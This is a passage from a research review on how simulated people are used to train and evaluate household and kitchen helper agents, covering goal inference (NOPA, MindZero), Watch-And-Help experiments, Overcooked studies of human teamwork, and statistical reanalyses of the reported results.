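The risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, $I$ is the intimacy of their relationship on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. In an invented example, the risk of biting the same burrito is 4, $\gamma$ is 1 and the effort of fetching a knife is 2. For close friends with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort of biting is 0.4, which is less than the effort of fetching a knife, so they bite. For colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2, the discomfort is 3.2, so they fetch the knife. If the colleagues bite anyway, an observer should suspect that there was no knife nearby. Participants reasoned in this way, but ordinary inverse planning, which has no term for the relationship,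 captured almost none of the pattern.

The model with discomfort correlated with people's judgements at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 in the three pairs of experiments. Chen and colleagues estimated that noise in people's answers limited the highest possible correlation to 0.996 or 0.997. They fitted the model to all but one of the stories and predicted the one left out, a check that Wang and colleagues' experiment lacks. When fitted only to food stories, the model still reached a correlation of 0.977 on stories about other things, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret.

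These figures are far higher than 0.779, but they come from an easier test. Chen and colleagues averaged over stories as well as people, so errors peculiar to one story can cancel out, while each of Wang and colleagues' data points is for one moment in one scene. Chen and colleagues' participants also read about the action rather than taking part in it. The model treats the pair as a single agent with a shared plan, so it can't address which of the two should fetch the knife. It does raise a concern for household simulations, because the same act may mean different things between spouses and between a host and a guest, and the standard formula doesn't account for this.

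### How people share out the work

Most of the evidence on how people divide a job comes from Overcooked-style games. In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, 28 pairs of people played in five kitchens without speaking, gesturing or making eye contact. They scored higher than any pairing that included a program, even when the program inferred its partner's intentions.

Some of these pairs divided a job between them in a way that none of the programs could have learned. One player picked up an onion and chopped it, which took one step, and the other collected it from the far side of the chopping board and carried it three steps to the pot. A player working alone needed eight steps. The program with theory of mind could not do the same, because it used its inferences only to avoid duplicating work. If its partner was nearer to a job, it left the job alone. Bayesian Delegation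 can plan this kind of hand-over, since it allows two cooks to share a sub-task, but it was not tested in these kitchens.

People also vary in how they divide the work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reanalyses the human games that Carroll and colleagues recorded in 2019, measuring one player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in the pot. A player who fills the pots while the partner serves would score close to 1 on onions and 0 on deliveries. In the three kitchens analysed, programs trained to imitate people did not cover the full range of splits found in human pairs. The comparison did not include an inverse planner, but the same simple measure could be used to evaluate one.

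Players can also change how they divide the work during a game. Schröder and colleagues had people cook together in Cooperative Cuisine, a game they built because grid kitchens like Wang and colleagues' simplify movement and time pressure. Players decided who did what as they went along, changed roles often and said little about it. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to fast, economical theory of mind. The behaviour fits that explanation, but cooks who simply took the nearest available job, as the Greedy agent does, would also change tasks often and say little.

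Real kitchens offer clues that these games leave out, such as where a partner is looking. Gavryushin (2026) objects that most theory-of-mind tests have a program answer questions about a video. *CoMind* instead tests whether the program can predict a partner's next action from earlier social cues, and compares its predictions with what people did in recordings of real collaboration.

None of these studies compares the sub-tasks people choose when working beside a partner with those an inverse planner would choose. Such a comparison could start with the salad example. When both cooks step towards the tomato, two Bayesian Delegation agents carry on together, and so do two Greedy agents, though for a different reason. A person might notice the clash and turn back for the lettuce. Recording which way people go in many such moments would test whether the model explains how people act, not only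 how they judge others.

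## Do simulated people act as real people do?

Puig and colleagues twice had real people take Alice's place, first doing household tasks alone and then with a helper. Alice's results were close to theirs on most measures. The clear exception was that people coped better than Alice when the helper had the wrong goal.

### Doing the tasks alone

In the first experiment, six people controlled Alice's character through a web interface. They did 30 of the test tasks, six from each of the five activities, with two people attempting each task. On average they needed slightly fewer steps than Alice (p = .11). If people and Alice were equally fast, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

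Eight other people then rated recordings for human likeness. Each task had one recording of Alice and one of a person, and each rater watched 15 of the 60. Puig and colleagues told the raters the character's goal and asked them to judge its choices, not the animation. The raters scored, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the character behaved as a human would. Alice averaged 3.38 and the people 3.72 (p = .19).

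Puig and colleagues conclude that Alice's plans are similar to people's. The results allow for that, but a gap that isn't statistically significant may simply mean that the study was too small to detect it. The test on the ratings gave a t-value of 1.35 with 29 degrees of freedom. Since t is the average gap divided by its standard error, the standard error is 0.34/1.35, or about 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

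$$0.34 \pm 2.045 \times \frac{0.34}{1.35},$$

or about −0.18 to 0.85. Alice might therefore look slightly more human than the people did, or fall short of them by most of a point on a five-point scale. The people themselves scored only 0.72 above the neutral midpoint, so a gap of 0.85 would put Alice below neutral.

To show that Alice and people are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what gap was too small to matter, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. With ratings that vary this much, they would have needed about 120 tasks instead of 30 to narrow the interval to plus or minus a quarter of a point.

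In their written comments, raters said that people sometimes looked more efficient than Alice because they didn't search unlikely places or keep going back and forth between rooms. They also said that Alice mostly behaved similarly but occasionally went through the rooms in an odd order.

Alice's uniform starting beliefs would produce this. Suppose, for illustration, that a wine glass is in the cabinet 70% of the time and in the drawer, in the fridge or on the counter 10% of the time each. Someone who tries the cabinet first looks in 1.6 places on average, while Alice, who thinks all four places are equally likely, looks in 2.5. Her disadvantage would grow in an apartment with more cupboards and disappear if the simulator placed objects at random.

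The experiment also made participants act more like planners than people usually do at home. Puig and colleagues showed them the exact goal, told them to finish as fast as possible and limited them to Alice's actions. They could click on a visible object and choose an action such as "open" from a menu, or use the arrow keys to step and turn. Someone laying a table at home may forget the forks, stop to answer the phone or decide that wine glasses are too much trouble. The experiment tested whether people given Alice's problem solve it roughly as she does, which is narrower than testing whether she behaves like a person at home.

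### Doing them with a helper

In the second experiment, 12 people split 90 trials, which covered the same 30 tasks with each of three helpers. Each person did seven or eight trials and worked with every helper at least twice. The first helper used a planner like Alice's, with a goal inferred from her demonstration. The second, a hybrid, had learned by trial and error which sub-goal to pursue, but planned its individual actions. The third used the same planner as the first, with a goal chosen at random.

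The three helpers ranked in the same order when working with people as when working with Alice. After each trial, participants rated how much the helper knew about the true goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job, and these ratings agreed with the scores. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because three helpers can be ranked in only six ways and Puig and colleagues deliberately gave one of them the wrong goals.

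The researchers also compared the scores themselves. A pair that finishes in $T$ steps scores $1 - 0.004T$, and a pair that runs out of time scores −1. Finishing at step 100 scores 0.6, and finishing just before the limit scores close to 0, which is still a full point more than running out of time. The table shows these comparisons beside those from the first experiment. In the last column, 1 means the gap they observed, 0 means no gap, and a negative number means a gap in Alice's favour.

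| Measure | t | p | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed alone | 1.63 | .11 | −0.25 to 2.25 |
| Human-likeness rating | 1.35 | .19 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Score with the planning helper | 1.78 | .1 | −0.15 to 2.15 |
| Score with the hybrid helper | 0.50 | .62 | −3.1 to 5.1 |
| Score with the random-goal helper | 2.36 | .03 | 0.1 to 1.9 |

All five gaps favour the people, but they aren't independent, because the tasks are the same and someone who is faster alone will tend to be faster with help. They still suggest a small real advantage that 30 tasks were too few to confirm.

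Only the gap with the random-goal helper is significant at the usual threshold, and it would not be after a correction for testing three helpers. But here the recordings show what people did differently.

### When the helper has the wrong goal

Alice and the random-goal helper came into conflict in 40% of all runs, but in 65% of those that involved putting groceries away or preparing a meal. The rate is probably higher because the two activities have overlapping lists of objects. All seven foods that can belong in the fridge in a groceries task can also belong on the dinner table in a meal task, so a helper that confuses the two activities will keep moving the right food to the wrong place.

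Alice, the simulated person, kept competing with this helper for the same objects, sometimes until time ran out. Real people noticed the conflict, as in the struggle over the wine glass, and finished the other parts of the task first, so they completed more tasks with this helper than Alice did.

The tactic works partly because the test ends a run as soon as every goal predicate is true at the same time. If the glass goes on the table last, the run ends before the helper can take it away. In a real home, the helper would carry it to the dishwasher again, and the person would have to say something.

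A simulated person that pursues only its own goal may be adequate when the helper has a reasonable idea of that goal, since Alice showed no clear difference from people in that case. But Alice is least like a person when the helper misjudges the goal, and Watch-And-Help is designed to test whether helpers can work out goals. Helpers often get them partly wrong. In tasks that mixed two activities, about a third of the predicates that the helper inferred were mistaken.

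The exception better supports the view that a simulated person must infer what its partner is doing, though it doesn't prove it. Puig and colleagues say that people recognised the helper's conflicting aims, and participants could tell a well-informed helper from a confused one when asked afterwards. But a much simpler agent could have broken the loop without any idea of what the helper wanted, by following a rule such as "leave until last anything that someone has undone twice".

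### Would an agent that infers its partner's task have yielded?

Wang and colleagues report that, in the cooking tests, agents using Bayesian Delegation could break a deadlock by yielding to a partner, as long as this meant net progress on one of the sub-tasks. Pairs of one such agent and one of another type made 4.0 shuffles (actions that undo the previous one) per run, compared with 5.1 for pairs that included a Fixed Beliefs agent and 6.6 for pairs that included a Greedy one.

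But all those cooks were making the same dish. Bayesian Delegation considers only the sub-tasks of a shared recipe, and putting the wine glass in the dishwasher would not be one of them. Suppose such an agent took Alice's place, with a glass and a plate still to go on the table, and saw Bob carrying the glass away. If the plates are in that direction, the step costs from the salad example make his step about 17 times as likely if he is fetching a plate as if he is bringing the glass. Starting from even odds, the agent would become 95% sure that Bob was dealing with the plate. It would then try to bring the glass to the table itself, which would put it in conflict with Bob.

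It would also have trouble learning from the experience, because its beliefs would reset each time the glass left the table, so it would forget that Bob had taken the glass before.

The outcome changes if the agent includes the mistake among the possibilities it considers. If "Bob wants the glass in the dishwasher" starts with a probability of 0.1 and "Bob is bringing it to the table" with 0.9, one step towards the dishwasher raises the first to about 0.66, and a second step raises it to 0.97. The agent could then predict that Bob would take the glass again, and a planner that used this prediction would leave the glass until last. An inferring agent should therefore yield as people did, but only if its designer has allowed for a helper that is wrong about the goal.

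### The case for recorded human play

Many researchers would start from recordings of people instead of a planner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why a wrong idea of one's partner does more harm in cooperation than in competition. In their small competitive example, the agent plans for the human's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent and the human share their points. The agent aims for 8, assuming the human will make the best choice, but the human chooses badly and they get 1.

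For each of five Overcooked-AI kitchens, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on about 16 recorded games between people to predict a player's next action. One helper then practised with this network, while others practised with copies of themselves or with a population of trained agents. Sixty people each played with one type of helper. The helper that practised with the network scored significantly higher overall, beating the others in three kitchens and roughly matching the best of them in the other two.

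The helpers trained by self-play had learned habits that people don't share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. A planner had a similar problem with a partner trained to imitate people, because it planned for one that moved without hesitation, and human play is much slower.

Recordings of people capture hesitation that planners don't reproduce. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that people in recorded games stood still for roughly 40% to 65% of time steps, probably because the game runs too fast for them. Its near-optimal self-play agent never waited. Puig and colleagues' task was scored in steps, not seconds, so comparing their participants with Alice would not have shown this difference.

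A single imitation also represents an average player, while real players vary. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GAMMA, which uses a neural network to compress each recorded game into a short list of numbers describing the player's style. The network can also turn such a list back into behaviour, so new lists produce new partners, including some whose styles fall between the recorded ones. To make the partners more humanlike, Liang and colleagues average the lists from human games and draw new ones around that average.

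Eighty people worked with the resulting helpers in two difficult kitchens. In the more complex one, a helper trained with an ordinary imitation of people did better than every earlier method that used only simulated partners. Combining simulated games with a small number of human ones gave the best results in both kitchens, beating the best earlier method by 60% in one and 43% in the other. This is strong evidence that recordings of people are worth having when a simulated person is used to prepare a helper for real people.

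### What the planners can reply

Agents trained to imitate people also get stuck. Carroll and colleagues found that theirs repeatedly walked into each other, and had to add a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place. In the two kitchens where coordination was hardest, these agents scored well below people.

The imitations also do not adapt to their partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, helpers trained by self-play kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned a helper's habits during a game and worked around them, but the imitations could not. Recordings of people playing with each other contain few examples of people dealing with a machine that makes mistakes or will not change course. Alice showed much the same failing over the wine glass.

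Imitation also needs a lot of data for each new place. Yang and colleagues trained a network on games from 40 kitchens, and it never delivered a soup in the test kitchens. It still predicted moves about as well as better versions did, mostly by overestimating how often the player would wait. A simulated person can therefore predict individual human actions fairly well and still fail at the task.

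They solved this by first training the network to play almost perfectly and then adjusting it to the recordings. This worked because people, though imperfect, act more like good planners than random ones. Planning-based simulations start from this assumption.

But Yang and colleagues didn't test this with real people. The games came from a program that planned its way to the next job and stood still half the time, and only its rate of pausing was fitted to human play. They also tried fitting the program in other ways, and the version that came closest to human scores was the worst at predicting human moves, so even choosing what to match is not straightforward.

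A helper may not need to train with realistic partners to work well with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a helper without human data, using self-play partners from a wide range of generated kitchens. It scored higher with 73 real players than the five alternatives did, but none of those had learned from human data either, so the result doesn't show whether training with or without human data is better.

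The kitchen evidence favours combining a planner, which keeps the simulated person competent in unfamiliar places, with recordings, which supply pauses and habits. It is an open question whether this would also work in Alice's apartments.

### The mistakes people make at home

Alice makes mistakes when she searches, but she never forgets what she is doing. Real people lose track of familiar tasks, and some of the people who most need a helper do this often.

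In *When minimal assistance is not enough*, occupational therapists observed older adults doing everyday tasks in their own homes. The adults made critical errors at every stage, but mostly while carrying out the task. Even those with no diagnosis of cognitive impairment were at risk. The therapists usually began with hints or questions, and gave more direct help when safety was at stake or repeated hints had not worked.

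Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HelpMeOut*, point out that household tests, including Watch-And-Help, assume that the person does everything correctly. Their test covers nine kinds of error. In one example, someone making instant coffee picks up a fork instead of a spoon and never stirs the cup. Other errors include doing steps in the wrong order, repeating an action and going to the wrong cupboard. The most common error is leaving out a step, which accounts for 5,346 of the 12,746 errors in the collection.

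The program that generates these errors gives each part of a task an activation level, which represents how strongly the person has it in mind:

$$u_k = \theta_{\text{goal}}(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})^k + \epsilon_k$$

Here $k$ is the position of the part in the task, starting from zero, and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. If $u_k$ falls below a threshold, the person leaves that part out. For an impaired person, $\theta_{\text{goal}}$ is 0.48 and $\theta_{\text{decay}}$ is 0.20. The average $u_k$ therefore falls from 0.48 to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.25 over the first four parts, so later parts are more likely to be forgotten. When the person remembers a part, there is still a 12% chance of another kind of error, such as using the wrong tool.

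The rationality parameter β doesn't capture this kind of forgetting. Someone who wants two plates and a wine glass on the table but forgets the glass may make no wasteful moves, so their actions look the same as those of someone who wanted only the plates. An inverse planner would probably infer the smaller goal, and a helper that relied on it would leave the glass in the cupboard.

A departure from a plan is not a reliable sign of a mistake. *HelpMeOut* includes a monitor that is given the goal, plans the task and raises an alarm when the person's actions make the remaining plan longer. It raised false alarms in 62% of the runs without errors, because there are many correct ways to do a household task and few are the shortest. On a smaller set of runs, human observers raised false alarms in only 17% of those without errors and spotted 73% of the errors at the right moment.

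The runs are artificial, not recorded in a home. Two clinical experts judged most of the generated errors plausible. The error rates come from studies of people with stroke, brain injury or dementia, so they don't measure how often a healthy adult makes mistakes such as forgetting to stir the coffee.

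## What helper agents learn from a simulated person

A helper agent that trains with a simulated person can learn to infer what the person wants and how to help. It can also pick up the simulated person's habits, such as always fetching the nearest object first, which a real partner may not share. A speedup figure combines the effects of all three. In most of the household tests, though, the designers trained goal inference and helping separately, or wrote one of them by hand, so readers can often tell what a helper has learned.

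### Learning goals from demonstrations

In the 2020 version of Watch-And-Help, the helper, Bob, learned about goals only from the simulated person, Alice. To train Bob's goal classifier, Puig and colleagues generated an extra 5,303 demonstrations by Alice, each labelled with her true goal.

On new goals from a single household activity, 85% of the predicates the classifier inferred were in the goal (precision 0.85), and it found 96% of the goal's predicates (recall 0.96). Chance performance was below 0.1 on both measures.

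The classifier took each demonstration as input in the form of a series of states. Given only the last state, its precision fell to 0.79 and its recall to 0.75. Given Alice's actions instead, both rose to 0.99, probably in large part because she picks up only what her goal calls for, so a list of the objects she has moved is almost a list of her goal predicates. A classifier that relied on this pattern would make mistakes with someone who lifts a cup out of the way to reach the plates behind it.

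The classifier's precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.64 on goals that mixed two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. Puig and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Each training goal came from a single activity, so the classifier learned which predicates go together in those tasks, and the mixed goals didn't fit those patterns.

The planning helper, acting on these inferences, lowered the success rate on mixed tasks from 95.4% for Alice alone to 88.6%, but it still achieved an average speedup of 0.21. This is possible because a failed task can't lower the average very much. Suppose Alice needs 100 steps for each of ten tasks. With help, nine of them take 75 steps, a speedup of 0.33 each, and the tenth runs out of time at 250 steps, which counts as −0.6. The average speedup is still 0.24.

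Bob does little harm if he misses a predicate, because Alice will satisfy it herself, but if he wrongly adds one, he may carry off something she has just put in place.

### Learning how to help

The planning helper learned goals from Alice but did not learn how to help, because it used much the same planner as she did. The hybrid helper learned which sub-goal to pursue through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It earned 2 points whenever a goal predicate became true, whether Alice or Bob made it true, and lost 0.1 points at every step. With five predicates to satisfy, a pair that finishes in 60 steps earns 10 − 6 = 4 points, and a pair that takes 90 steps earns 1. Both pairs get the same 10 points for satisfying the predicates, so the helper can increase its reward only by saving time.

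This helper trained alone first and then alongside Alice. The researchers always gave it her true goal during training, so it didn't learn to work out what she wanted, but it could learn which jobs to leave to her. Puig and colleagues don't report results for a version trained only alone, so it isn't clear how much training with Alice helped.

Another helper learned everything by reinforcement learning. It chose sub-goals the same way as the hybrid, but used a second network instead of a planner to choose individual actions. That network was trained without Alice and usually failed to put objects where they belonged. The helper did no better than one that acted at random. Since the hybrid helped effectively with the same method of choosing sub-goals, the problem was in handling objects, not in what the helper learned from Alice.

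Even random actions sometimes help. If Bob happens to open a cupboard while Alice is in the room, she sees what is inside and can skip that cupboard or go straight to the object she needs. But over 100 tasks, Alice with a random helper did not differ significantly from Alice alone (p = .17).

Opening cupboards is also likely to help Alice more than it would help a person, because she starts by assigning every location the same probability. In the earlier example of a wine glass in one of four places, Alice needs 2.5 looks on average, while someone who knows it is in the cabinet 70% of the time needs 1.6. If Bob has already opened one of the four places at random, Alice's average falls by 0.75 to 1.75, and the other person's falls by 0.3 to 1.3. A helper rewarded for saving Alice's time could therefore learn to open more doors than a person would find useful.

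The Smart Help test penalizes unnecessary help, so the helper has to learn when to hold back. Cao and colleagues built one part of the helper to estimate the person's goal and physical abilities together, and another to learn a helping policy from those estimates. Unlike the hybrid, this helper therefore has to learn about the person and how to help in the same task.

### Guessing the goal while the person works

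In Online Watch-And-Help, the 2023 version in which the helper sees everything but gets no demonstration, the simulated person may have any of 661 goals. Setting the table has 12, which vary by the number of places (one, two or three), the type of glass (water or wine) and the table (kitchen or coffee). Loading the dishwasher and stocking the fridge have 315 each, because the person may want any mix of three to seven objects from four types. Preparing a meal has 18 and getting snacks has one. Ordinary inverse planning would need a plan for each goal and would have to update it as the apartment changed.

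The helper agent NOPA (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance) considers only 20 proposals at a time, which come from a neural network. Puig and colleagues trained the network on 6,000 episodes of the simulated person working alone, or on 300 in a second version. Its input is the change in the count of each of 136 predicates in the apartment since the start. The input leaves out the order of the changes, because that order could differ greatly from any in the solo episodes when a helper is also at work.

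The comparison also leaves out who moved what. If the helper puts a plate on the wrong table, the network could infer that the person wants it there.

NOPA then narrows down the proposals by inverse planning. For each one, it uses a planner to predict what the person would do over the next 15 steps if that were the goal. Each time the person acts, NOPA drops the proposals whose predicted plans don't include that action. Once no proposals are left, or the 15 steps are up, the network supplies 20 new ones based on the current state of the apartment.

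In one of Puig and colleagues' examples, the person is setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walks towards the dishwasher, so NOPA drops goals that involve nearby apples and salmon. At step 8 the person takes a fork. NOPA now assigns high probability to goals that include at least one place setting, and the helper, which has been standing still, goes to get a plate. At step 10 the person heads for the kitchen table, which identifies the location. The number of places becomes clear only as the person collects more items.

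Dropping a goal after one unexpected action can rule out the correct goal. Someone setting a table may take the plates first when the planner predicted forks. NOPA partly protects against this because several of the 20 proposals can share a goal but have different plans for reaching it. If all of those proposals fail, the network can propose the same goal again.

However, a fresh set of proposals loses any evidence from actions that didn't change the apartment. If the person has walked most of the way to the dishwasher without touching anything, the network can't use that walk, although their next few actions may provide the same clue.

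The probabilities also become coarser as proposals are eliminated. NOPA estimates the probability that a sub-goal is needed as the share of remaining proposals that include it. With 20 proposals left, that share can change by as little as 0.05, but with two it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If only one is left, every sub-goal in it gets a probability of 1, even if the proposal remained by luck.

### Choosing what to help with

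NOPA doesn't commit to one of the surviving goals. It looks for a sub-goal that would be useful under many of them, and gives each possible sub-goal $e$ the value

$$V(e) = w_r\,p(e)\,\max\big(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0\big) - w_c\,L_H(e) - w_m\big(D(s^0,\hat{s}(e)) - D(s^0,s^t)\big).$$

Here $p(e)$ is the probability that the sub-goal is needed, $L_M(e)$ is the number of steps the person would take to reach it, and $L_H(e)$ is the number the helper would take. NOPA takes $L_M$ from the predicted plan that reaches the sub-goal soonest. If the sub-goal appears only in a final goal, beyond the 15 predicted steps, NOPA sets $L_M$ to 100.

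The first term is the expected saving in time, and the second penalises the helper's own effort. The third penalises moving things away from where they started. In it, $D$ measures how much two states of the apartment differ, $s^0$ is the starting state, $s^t$ is the present state and $\hat{s}(e)$ is the state after the helper has reached the sub-goal. The three $w$ values are weights.

Leave out the third term for a moment and set the other two weights to 1, as Puig and colleagues did. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get a plate onto the table and the helper would need 8. If the probability that the plate is needed is 0.8, the sub-goal scores

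$$0.8 \times (30-8) - 8 = 9.6,$$

and if the probability is 0.2, it scores

$$0.2 \times (30-8) - 8 = -3.6.$$

The helper can also wait by leaving an object where it started, which takes no steps and changes nothing, so waiting scores zero. The helper therefore goes for the plate only if the probability is above 8/22, or about 0.36. Even a sub-goal that is certain to be needed scores above zero only if the person would take more than twice as long as the helper to complete it.

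The third term, which has a weight of 5, makes the helper more cautious. If moving the plate adds one unit to $D$, both scores fall by 5, and the probability now has to exceed 0.59. The same term rewards the helper for putting back an object that turned out not to be needed. If doing so lowers $D$ by one unit, it is worthwhile only when it takes fewer than five steps.

The formula also explains why NOPA sometimes hands things over. Say that the person certainly needs a plate, but the kitchen table and the coffee table are equally likely destinations. In an invented case, the person would take 30 steps to get the plate to either table and the helper would take 10, so each table scores 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. Handing the plate to the person is useful whichever table it is for. If the helper can do that in 8 steps, and the person would need 20 to pick the plate up alone, the handover scores 12 −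 8 = 4. (These figures ignore the third term.)

### NOPA with parts removed

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA in 100 episodes, set in two apartments not used in its training, and ran each episode three times. A planning helper that knew the true goal reached an average speedup of 1.29, which they treat as the upper limit. NOPA had the highest speedup among the helpers that did not know the goal.

Without inverse planning, the speedup was significantly lower. The network kept proposing goals that didn't fit the person's actions, and accurate guesses came much later in the task. Goal inference also became much worse when Puig and colleagues replaced the neural network's proposals with uniformly random ones. With 661 possible goals, 20 random draws would include any particular goal only about 3% of the time, and about 95% of the draws would involve the dishwasher or the fridge.

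Another helper used the same network but acted only on its top guess about the person's goal. It did worse than NOPA, particularly when the network had trained on just 300 episodes, because keeping several guesses helps more when the guesses are poor.

The comparison that best separates helping from goal inference is with a helper that kept NOPA's inferences but chose its actions by making a plan for each remaining goal and taking the most common first action. It also helped less than NOPA, so some of NOPA's advantage comes from the value formula. Removing the formula's third term, which makes the helper return unneeded objects, lowered the speedup only slightly but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

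A helper that ignored the person's actions and looked for a sub-goal common to many randomly chosen goals achieved little.

Only NOPA's network learns from the simulated person, and it learns which goals are likely. Puig and colleagues wrote the formula for helping and set the formula's weights themselves.

### Learning goals without being told them

NOPA's network needs the true goal of every training episode, which would be hard to record in real homes. Zhang and colleagues designed MindZero to train a small language model without goal labels. At each step, the model reads a description of the apartment and of what the person has done, proposes goals and gives each a probability. Its reward depends on how well those goals explain the person's actions:

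$$R = \sum_{i} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t}\mid g_i, s_{1:t})\,P(g_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $g_i$ is a proposed goal and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. $P(a_{1:t}\mid g_i,s_{1:t})$ is the likelihood of the observed actions under that goal, and $P(g_i)$ is how plausible the goal was to begin with. The last sum is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

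Suppose the person has picked up a plate and the model proposes two possible goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher. Suppose also that the likelihood multiplied by the prior is 0.09 for the table and 0.01 for the dishwasher. If the model puts all its probability on the table, the reward is log 0.09, or −2.41. An even split gives −2.81. The reward is highest, at −2.30, when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which are the ones Bayes' rule gives. The reward therefore trains the model to approximate the result of inverse planning in a single pass, without running a planner for each goal.

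The entropy bonus keeps the model from learning to put all its probability on one goal. Without the bonus, certainty about the table in the same example still scores −2.41, but the score for the correct probabilities falls to −2.63.

The prior keeps the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment. Such a goal would make almost any action look sensible, so the model could earn a high likelihood without inferring anything. In the household test, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, scores both how plausible each goal is and how well it fits the actions. Putting an apple in the dishwasher, for example, would get a very low score. The small model thus learns partly from the simulated person's behaviour and partly from the larger model's estimates of how people behave.

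The prompts for these judgements resemble those in *AutoToM* (2025), the inverse planner that ROTE outperformed in the test described earlier. AutoToM has a language model estimate the probabilities from scratch for every question, which takes many calls to the model. Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of their helping tests because it was too slow, but compared it with MindZero on questions about what a person in an apartment wants or believes. With the small model Qwen3-4B, AutoToM answered 54.7% correctly, while MindZero answered 72.7% with less than a tenth of the computation. AutoToM reached 80.2% with a stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash.

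### How much MindZero helps the simulated person

In the helping tests, Zhang and colleagues used NOPA's planner to choose the helper's actions and varied only the source of the goals. The model did not learn how to help, so differences in speedup reflect the goals it proposed. Random goals gave a speedup of −2.2%.

| Language model | Speedup without MindZero training | Speedup with it |
|---|---|---|
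| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | – |

A speedup of 19.1% shortens a 100-step task to about 84 steps. The trained Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged its answers in training. This is plausible because checking whether a goal fits someone's actions is easier than proposing good goals at every step. The lead over Gemini-3-Flash is small for a test of 16 episodes, even with three runs of each. The larger models also had to answer without extended reasoning, because a helper has to keep up with the person.

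Llama-3.2-3B improved little because it couldn't write its goals in the required format. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on answers from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and it seems to have learned that model's poor guesses along with the format. It still scored 77.8% on the questions about wants and beliefs after MindZero training, the best of the three small models, but those questions only required it to choose between two answers. Picking the right goal from a pair is evidently not enough to help someone.

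Zhang and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B version with parts of the method removed. Without the prior, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. With a single goal instead of several, it fell to 10.3%, because early in a task the person's actions fit many goals. Without the entropy bonus, it fell to 5.2%. This last result is surprising, because even a model that puts all its probability on one of several goals should do about as well as a model that proposes just one. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference between 5.2% and 10.3% may partly be chance.

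MindZero and NOPA define speedup the same way, so 19.1% is 0.191 on NOPA's scale. That is far below the 1.29 of the helper that knew the goal, but NOPA's test had 100 episodes and five activities, while MindZero's had 16 episodes and four. MindZero's prompt also lists the possible kinds of task and includes the rule that everything goes to one location, whereas NOPA's helpers did not get the list of activities. Zhang and colleagues did not run NOPA's goal network on their episodes, so their results can't show which method infers goals better.

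A planner generated the behaviour in MindZero's household helping data, although Zhang and colleagues describe MindZero as learning from human behaviour. The training data had only 20 episodes, with 968 steps in all. Zhang and colleagues report that training and testing used different apartments, but their appendix lists apartment 3 for both. If the appendix is right, one of the two test apartments was also used in training.

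### Learning the simulated person's habits

In MindZero's simpler test, a simulated person on a grid of 100 squares wants to put two of eight coloured objects side by side, and always fetches the nearer one and carries it to the other. Zhang and colleagues described this habit in the prompt for MindZero's model and had it name the nearer object first in every guess. The untrained models did not get this hint. MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two different models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none, because their guesses kept changing and the helper kept turning round. Some of that gap may come from the hint rather than the training.

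NOPA has a similar advantage, because the planner that predicts the person's next 15 steps also controls the simulated person. The predictions can still differ from the person's actions, since planning involves chance, but NOPA never has to predict someone who plans in a fundamentally different way. A person who likes to lay out all the glasses before touching a plate might cause it to discard the right goal repeatedly.

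A robot can usefully learn the habits that distinguish one simulated person from another. Ma et al. gave their simulated people lasting traits and routines so that a robot could adapt to each of them over several days. He et al. use ten such people and report that their intentions and tasks differ enough to tell them apart. If a robot learns when one of these people likes to read, it has learned something about that person, and the same method might work on a real person's routine. However, it has learned only a rule of the program if it finds that people always fetch the nearest object first.

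Testing a helper with a simulated person it didn't train with can show whether it depends on its training partner's quirks. *AssistanceZero* (2025) does this with assistants for a building task. The paper says it is unclear how to obtain a good simulated human. It creates eight, trains an assistant with each, and tests every assistant with the other seven for 100 episodes per pairing. Some of the simulated humans imitated recordings of people, and others combined imitation with planning. Those that combined the two predicted human actions well and built at about the same rate as people.

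A more realistic simulated person may not be a better training partner. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained robots with eight simulated drivers and with six simulated people handing over an object. They tested each robot with every type of simulated partner in its task, using versions fitted to separate recordings. None of the usual statistical measures of realism consistently identified the best training partner. Two of the driver models scored well on several of these measures but had crash rates of 63% and 49%.

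Jiang and colleagues also found that a robot could do better after training with a different kind of partner from the one used in testing, even when the researchers knew in advance what kind of partner the test would use. Neither task is a household chore, and the partners in the final tests were also programs.

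## Do helpers developed with a simulated person help real people?

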